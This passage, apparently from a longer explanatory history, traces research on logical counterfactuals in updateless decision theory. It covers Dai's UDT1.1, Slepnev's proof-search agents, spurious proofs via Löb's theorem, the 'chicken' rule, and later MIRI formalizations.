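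The disagreement continued after both early theories. Soares, quoted on LessWrong, recalls that Dai does not endorse the causal graphs in Functional Decision Theory and is holding out for an approach based on evidential conditioning under logical uncertainty.

### Which computations depend on the agent's?

Nesov started with the relation that any such graph would have to represent. In August 2009 he wrote that an agent can control any mathematical structure if each "knows about" the other. He called this relation logical dependence. It holds between two computations when the output of one bears on the output of the other, even if neither physically causes the other.

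Nesov illustrated it with a perfect simulation of a person's mind, sent away on a spaceship. As long as the person and the simulation receive no outside information, or both receive the same information, the two computations stay identical and the person can "control" what the simulation does. But if the person learns something that the simulation doesn't, the person can't use that knowledge, or any conclusion drawn from it, to control the simulation. Nesov connected this with counterfactual mugging. To control what happens where the coin landed the other way, the agent has to decide without using its knowledge of how the coin landed, because the two situations don't share that fact.

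Nesov asked Yudkowsky whether Pearl's graphs could capture this idea. Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent could use a graph it never updated, but that deciding which computations resembled its own would be a problem of logic, outside the domain of causal graphs. Nesov then asked where the causal graphs came from. He suspected that a structure able to represent logical dependence would already contain whatever the graphs captured. If so, a theory of logical dependence would derive causal graphs and couldn't use them as its foundation.

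*Operationalizing FDT*, a later attempt to define causal graphs over logical facts, shows why deriving them is hard. It starts from an agent whose model of the world assigns joint probabilities to logical facts, and tries to infer the graph's arrows from the pattern of dependencies among them. This requires that the agent not already know the facts. For example, an observer who has worked out 123 × 456 already knows what both calculators will show, so no correlation is left from which to infer an arrow.

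In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much logical dependence there was in a simple case. Dai imagined that Omega asks two people to design one AI each, and the AIs then play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's code. He thought the designers' decisions were logically independent, so each would want an AI that defects. Yudkowsky replied that Dai was applying the same argument to both designers and expecting both to follow it, which was itself a logical dependence.

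The disagreement is about the same two numbers as in the mugging. Suppose that mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. If a and b are now the probabilities that the other player cooperates, given that this one cooperates or defects, cooperating is worth 3a and defecting is worth 1 + 4b. An agent with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 cooperates, since 2.4 is more than 1.8. With 0.7 and 0.3 it defects, since 2.1 is less than 2.2. Some dependence between the players therefore isn't enough to justify cooperation, and the agent has to know how strong the dependence is.

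### Choosing a whole policy at once

Dai soon found a separate flaw in his algorithm. He had assumed that if S found the best output for each input, those outputs would together form the best overall strategy, because the module would account for correlations between different runs of S. In February 2010, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* presented an apparent counterexample. Two copies of an agent with the same preferences receive different inputs, 1 and 2, and each must return A or B. The result is worth 20 if their outputs differ and nothing if they match. If the module treats the copies as reasoning alike, it predicts matching outputs whether a copy returns A or B, so both options get a value of zero.

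Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, first ignores its input and compares complete mappings from inputs to outputs. Two of the four mappings here, "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2", are worth 20. A fixed rule for breaking ties, such as alphabetical order, makes both copies pick the first. Each copy then looks up its own input and returns the corresponding output.

The repair relies on the copies having the same code and preferences. Dai also asked about two agents that are identical except for their preferences. They again earn nothing if they choose alike, but if they choose differently, one gets 4 and the other gets 5. Each agent prefers to get 5, so they rank the mappings differently, and Dai saw no principled way for them to agree on a mapping.

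In 2011, Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out both versions in mathematical notation. In UDT1, the module is a function M(X, Y, E), which gives the probability of a combination of execution histories E if the algorithm returns Y on input X. In UDT1.1 it is M(f, E), where f is a complete mapping. The agent finds the f* that maximizes

EU(f) = Σ over E of M(f, E) × U(E)

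and then returns f*(X). The calculation of f* doesn't use the input, so an agent that remembers f* has to do it only once.

M can be any nonnegative function whose values sum to 1 for each mapping. As McAllister notes, the formalism doesn't specify how much of the programs' source code M can read, because Dai hadn't explained how the module works. In the mugging, the program calls S only on "heads", so choosing a complete mapping is equivalent to choosing one output, but the agent still needs a and b. The definition allows a = 1 and b = 0, which make the agent pay, and also a = b = 0.5, which make it refuse.

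This freedom led to a dispute over the game with two copies. McAllister pointed out that the original UDT1 could win it with a suitable M, for instance one that assigns probability 1 to the second copy returning B if the first returns A. Nesov called this cheating because McAllister had picked M to produce an answer he already knew to be right, and the same method could "prove" that some UDT1 agent makes the worst possible choice.

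McAllister responded with three conditions that don't refer to winning. M must assign certainty to one outcome for each output. For the output the agent actually returns, that outcome must be correct. For any other output, it must be what would happen if someone interfered with the algorithm and forced that output on that one input. He then showed, case by case, that every possible function that meets these conditions wins the game.

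He was not optimistic that this would hold in general, and an example from LessWrong shows that it doesn't. An agent sees how a coin landed and asks for either $10 or $20. It gets the money only if a simulation of it, shown the other side of the coin, asks for the same amount. Suppose the agent asks for $10 whichever side it sees, and M correctly predicts that the simulation will ask for $10. Forcing the agent to ask for $20 on one side would create a mismatch and earn nothing, as M predicts. M therefore meets all three conditions, but the agent gets only $10. UDT1.1 gets $20 because it compares the two consistent policies directly.

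Nesov had a more basic objection to McAllister's conditions. He argued that the module should be a general algorithm that examines the world-programs and improves its estimates as it gets more computing power, so nobody should specify its answers separately for each game. If it cannot infer what the other copy will do, it should be uncertain. He thought building UDT agents was not yet an engineering problem, because nobody understood what mathematical intuition was supposed to be.

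## Agents that search for proofs, and how the problem got its name

In August 2010, Slepnev replaced Dai's unspecified module with a search that a programmer could write. *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, which began as an email to decision-theory-workshop, describes two programs, world() and agent(). world() runs a decision problem, calls agent() to get the agent's action, and returns a payoff. Neither program uses randomness, and agent() has access to the source code of both. The task is to write a single agent() that gets high payoffs from many worlds without knowing in advance what they look like.

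Slepnev's agent works as follows:

1. It goes through formal proofs up to a fixed maximum length, looking for theorems of the form "agent()==A implies world()==U", where A is an action and U a payoff.
2. When the search ends, it picks the theorem with the highest U.
3. It returns the A in that theorem.

In Newcomb's problem, let 1 stand for taking one box and 2 for taking both. The code of world() fills the opaque box unless agent() returns 2, and adds $1,000 only if agent() returns 2. Replacing each call to agent() with 1 proves "agent()==1 implies world()==1000000", and replacing each with 2 proves "agent()==2 implies world()==1000". The agent doesn't need to know its own code for either proof, and it returns 1 and gets the million.

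The "implies" in these theorems is the material conditional, so "agent()==2 implies world()==1000000000" is true if the agent returns 1. If the agent proved this statement, it would take both boxes. Slepnev argued that this can't happen. Suppose the search produced a proof that agent() does not return 2. A few more lines would then prove that returning 2 yields a billion dollars, or any other sum. The agent would therefore return 2, and its proof system would have proved something false. If the system proves only true statements, the agent can't discover during its search that the option it won't take is impossible, unless the proof is so close to the length limit that the extra lines don't fit.

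An outsider can use this argument to prove that the agent returns 1, but the agent can't, because the argument assumes that the agent's proof system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. A step-by-step record of the agent's run would also prove what it returns, but that record includes the entire proof search, so it is too long for the search to find.

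One reader asked why the agent needed proofs when it could replace the calls to agent() with each number in turn and run the program, much as Dai had proposed for Drescher's A6 example. Slepnev conceded that his algorithm added little in such cases. It helps more when world() contains another program that provably returns the same value as agent(), because the proof search can discover that the two values are equal.

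### Nesov's constant programs

Nesov developed this case in September 2010 in *Controlling Constant Programs*. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs a program called agent2(), which always gives the same output as agent() but may have very different code. The world is a constant program, meaning it takes no input and its code alone determines its output. Nothing in it is labeled as the part the agent can vary.

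An agent that treats the visible call to agent() as that part would hold agent2() fixed while varying its own act, and would take both boxes, just as it would after CDT's surgery. Nesov also wrote the same problem with the agent's action as an explicit input to the world, which makes this mistake even easier to make. He concluded that a problem statement shouldn't specify how the outcome depends on the agent, and that the agent should infer this from its own definition and the world's.

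Nesov called this ambient control. The agent exerts it wherever it can infer consequences from statements about its own decision. It usually can't prove "agent()==1" before choosing, but it can make the statement true by returning 1, which also makes all the statement's consequences true. If the agent can prove that agent2() returns the same value, one of those consequences is that the box is full.

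This means a person no longer has to draw a causal graph with the right shared node. But the agent now has to prove that the two programs agree, and Nesov had already pointed out to Salamon that this can be impossible. Ambient control is therefore limited to what the agent can prove.

Nesov ended with a short history of the idea. He credited Yudkowsky with the suggestion that a decision could control its surroundings through more points than the agent's physical location, and Dai with the first agent that would find those points for itself. Slepnev found an explicit algorithm, first for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and then in the more general form above. Slepnev traced his own work back through Nesov's ambient control to UDT and then TDT. He cited ambient control a month before Nesov explained it on LessWrong, presumably because the idea had already circulated on the mailing list.

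### Why a true conditional can mislead

Slepnev's agent uses only theorems, whereas Dai's module was supposed to supply probabilities. A commenter on Slepnev's post had once hoped to pick out good modules by checking how little probability they gave to false statements, and then found a counterexample. The world pays 1,000 if agent() returns 1, and 5 otherwise. A module gives 99% probability to each of these statements:

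- "agent()==1 implies world()==1"
- "agent()==2 implies world()==5"

An agent that trusts the module expects about 1 from the first action and about 5 from the second, so it returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, but the first is true only because the agent did not return 1. The module passes any test of truthfulness, yet the agent gets 995 less than it would have by returning 1. A commenter replied that a module can be completely truthful and "evil" at once, because a true statement need not be provable.

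Requiring proofs is not enough either. In March 2012, Slepnev published *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, crediting Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the danger. A spurious proof is a valid proof that if the agent takes a certain action, the outcome will be bad, but this conditional is true only because the proof leads the agent to avoid that action. In Slepnev's example, action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. A separate program, Q, gives the agent a proof. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action.

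Let X be the statement "action 1 pays 5, and any other action pays at most 5", where both halves are material conditionals about what the agent does. Q searches for a proof of X.

1. If X has a proof, Q finds it and gives it to the agent.
2. The agent checks the proof, accepts it and takes action 1, which pays 5.
3. Since the agent takes no other action, the second half of X is true as well. So if X is provable, X is true.
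4. The proof system can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if X is provable, then X" also proves X.
5. X therefore has a proof, and the agent settles for 5 instead of 10.

This defeats an agent that accepts any valid proof it receives, but not the 2010 agent, which completes its own search and chooses the action with the highest payoff it has found. That agent would also find the proof that action 2 yields 10, if its length limit allows. Slepnev described such earlier agents as well-behaved by construction, but warned that a designer could build a bad one by accident. If the branch that yields 10 contains a long calculation, the genuine proof gets longer, while the spurious one can leave the calculation out. A module that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then stop at the spurious one.

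### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov had formulated a defense in April 2011, which was to perform at once any action that implies an absurdity. Slepnev used it that December in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that always knows whether a given program will eventually stop. Here it tells the agent whether a formal system S, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, proves a given statement. The agent proceeds in three steps:

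1. If S proves that the agent does not take some action, it takes that action. Slepnev called this playing chicken with the universe.
2. Otherwise, for each action it looks for a payoff that S proves would follow. If some action has no such payoff, the agent gives up.
3. It takes the action with the highest payoff.

In Newcomb's problem, S proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If S also proved that one-boxing yields $42, it could conclude that the agent does not take one box, since the payoff can't be both. Step 1 would then make the agent take one box, so S would have proved a falsehood. Therefore, if S proves only truths, it proves only the honest conditional for each action.

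The model removes the length limit, which Slepnev disliked because nothing in the world program determines what it should be. It also defines the best action as the one that S proves to be best. But no real computer has a halting oracle. Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) describes a version without one. If the honest proofs have length at most L, then an honest and a spurious proof of that length combine into a proof, slightly longer than 2L, that the agent won't take the action. The agent needs to check for such proofs only up to that length. But this requires knowing L, and a commenter pointed out that changing how far the agent checks also changes its code, which could change L.

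*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) works out when an agent with an oracle needs this protection. One action pays $5 and another pays $10. For each action, the agent asks the oracle about possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first that is provable. Suppose it asks about $5 first for the $5 action and about $0 first for the $10 action. If the axioms proved that the agent takes the $5, they would also prove "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0", because the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent would then record $5 and $0, and take the $5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore do prove that the agent takes the $5, and it does.

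The agent can avoid this problem by first searching for a proof that some action yields the highest possible payoff. If it could prove that it avoids an action, it could also prove that the action yields this payoff, and so would take it, which is a contradiction. Benson-Tilsen proved that no other search order guarantees the best result for this class of agents, and observed that searching in this order amounts to playing chicken. He still found the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its knowledge of itself, and might delete the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities.

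### When the agent can simulate the predictor

Playing chicken keeps an agent from predicting itself too early, but an agent can also know too much about the predictor it faces. This happens in "Agent simulates predictor", a problem from Drescher that Slepnev made public in *Example decision theory problem*. It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has little computing power and the agent has enough to simulate it completely.

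Once the agent runs the simulation and learns the prediction, it no longer regards the prediction as depending on its choice, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. The predictor can work out that the agent will reason this way, so it leaves the opaque box empty. A weaker agent that couldn't run the simulation could have taken one box and left with $1 million. Knowing the answer destroys the correlation that the agent would have used, as it does for an observer who has already multiplied 123 by 456.

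According to a comment on *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, Drescher distilled the problem from a bargaining game in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player is paid their own number, and otherwise neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human, but this ability puts it at a disadvantage. A human who knows about it can write 9, because an agent that foresees the 9 and treats it as settled will do best by writing 1.

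Part of the trouble is that the agent may not trust the predictor's reasoning. In the discussion of *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, one participant noted that in two formal models of the problem, the agent's proof system does not prove that the predictor's is consistent. Taking both boxes may then be right, but the participant was worried that the agent proves one-boxing would yield nothing without also proving that it would yield $1,000,000.

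Nesov tried to extend the chicken rule to this case. His predictor fills the box only if it can prove that the agent will take one box. The agent takes both boxes if a short search shows that the predictor has predicted one-boxing. This is meant to keep the agent from learning the prediction itself, while still letting it learn what the prediction would be if it took one box. Nesov left it as an open problem to prove that both would then settle on one-boxing. Dai asked how the agent could know which parts of the world it should keep unpredictable in this way. Nesov replied that he had collected uses of a single trick and was not proposing a complete decision algorithm.

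### From "timeless" to "logical" counterfactuals

The problem had no settled name at first. Salamon's *Decision theory* called it "the problem of counterfactuals" in 2009 and referred to Yudkowsky's solution as "timeless" counterfactuals. The word "logical" appears in the discussion below Slepnev's August 2010 post. The commenter torekp had argued that counterfactuals are not mysterious, because they follow from physical laws. For example, doubling the temperature of an ideal gas in a sealed, rigid container would double its pressure. Slepnev didn't understand the objection, and Fallenstein replied by distinguishing two kinds of counterfactual.

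To evaluate a "physical" counterfactual, one changes the state of the world, for example by putting an apple in midair, and lets the laws of physics run. Fallenstein had once hoped to model decisions this way, by replacing the future self with one that had decided differently. But like CDT, this method recommends defecting against an identical copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Fallenstein therefore wanted to know "what would happen if this Turing machine would return a different result", and called this a "logical" counterfactual. Fallenstein added in the comment that it is not obvious what this means, or whether it means anything coherent, and treated Slepnev's post as one answer.

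Fallenstein put the word in quotation marks and explained it, which suggests that readers didn't yet know it as a term, though someone may have used it earlier on the private mailing list. torekp replied that people also need physical counterfactuals, since they have no access to their own source code and can imagine choosing differently without contradicting anything.

By December 2011, Slepnev was using the term without explanation. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, he complained of "silly logical counterfactuals", such as the provable claim that Santa would have appeared if the agent had chosen differently. He could not say exactly how these differ from serious ones. A reader suggested calling a conditional silly if it is easiest to prove by disproving its "if" part or proving its "then" part outright. Slepnev replied that the mailing list had already considered this, and that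 he could make the definition fail by tweaking the formal system to make some proofs longer.

The idea came up again around the time of a September 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. By then the term also covered false suppositions about arithmetic, such as that an even digit of pi is odd. Under one working definition, a statement was a consequence of a supposition if it had a short proof from the supposition, much shorter than any proof that the supposition was false.

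*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* shows why proof length can't be the whole answer. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if the axioms of arithmetic are consistent and 0 if they aren't. The agent takes action 1 only if the axioms prove that it pays 10. If the agent takes action 1, the axioms can prove both that it does so and that the payoff is 10, so they prove their own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, they must then be inconsistent, so the payoff is 0. This is a short proof that action 1 yields 0. Since the axioms are in fact consistent, they can't prove that the agent avoids action 1. Yet intuitively, action 1 would have paid 10.

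Fallenstein later joined MIRI and wrote two papers with Soares that brought the term into formal publications. In the "Logical Counterfactuals" section of *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) distinguish the physical output of an agent's hardware from the logical output of its algorithm. They credit Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with independently discovering that an agent should vary the logical output, and they state that no fully satisfactory formalization exists.

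In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) used the philosophers' word "counterpossible" for a counterfactual whose supposition is logically impossible. Some counterpossibles seem sensible. For example, most computer scientists believe that P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, differs from NP, the class whose solutions it can check quickly. It seems right to say that internet encryption would fail if the two were equal, and it would still seem right after a proof that they differ.

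The two attempts in the title are graphs with logical nodes and a proof search like Slepnev's. The search goes wrong when an agent uses it to evaluate a program other than itself. Suppose that High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1, and the program always returns Low. The axioms imply that it never returns Med, so they also imply that if it returned Med, it would get 3, because a false premise implies anything. A search that considers Med before High therefore selects Med as the program's best option. Slepnev had warned in 2010 that his method would "fail miserably" if one agent used it to reason about another. The search works for an agent that evaluates itself, but Soares and Fallenstein doubted that logical implication was the right basis for counterpossibles.

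Abram Demski (2015), in *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification*, separated two claims in TDT and UDT, that agents should use logical counterfactuals and that they should decide without updating. He described Dai's module as a blank to be filled in, and proposed filling it with whatever notion of counterfactual an agent would choose to adopt. In his example, Omega offers favorable bets on distant digits of pi, but only to agents it predicts will pay after losing. An agent that stops considering the case where it won once it sees a proof of the digit will refuse to pay, so it never gets an offer. Such an agent would want to keep giving weight to cases even after finding them logically impossible.

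### Where the problem stands

As of 2026, there is no accepted rule for logical counterfactuals. Soares recalled that Dai preferred conditioning under logical uncertainty to causal graphs. Demski avoids an explicit treatment of causality in *Understanding Trust*, a 2025 paper on which agent designs would persist when agents can modify themselves. He leaves it to each decision problem to specify what a modification can affect. Others think that agents don't need logical counterfactuals. On one view, there is no fact about what a program would have done otherwise. Before it chooses, the agent is uncertain of its output and can act on whatever conditionals it can prove. Such an agent works much like Slepnev's, so it still needs protection from spurious proofs. Another view is that an agent that acted differently would have had different source code, which makes the supposed action possible,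 much as in Schwarz's proposal. But if an agent has learned from long experience to turn left, then to evaluate turning right it must imagine having code that turns right despite the same experience. A world that produced such code might differ from the real one in ways unrelated to the turn.
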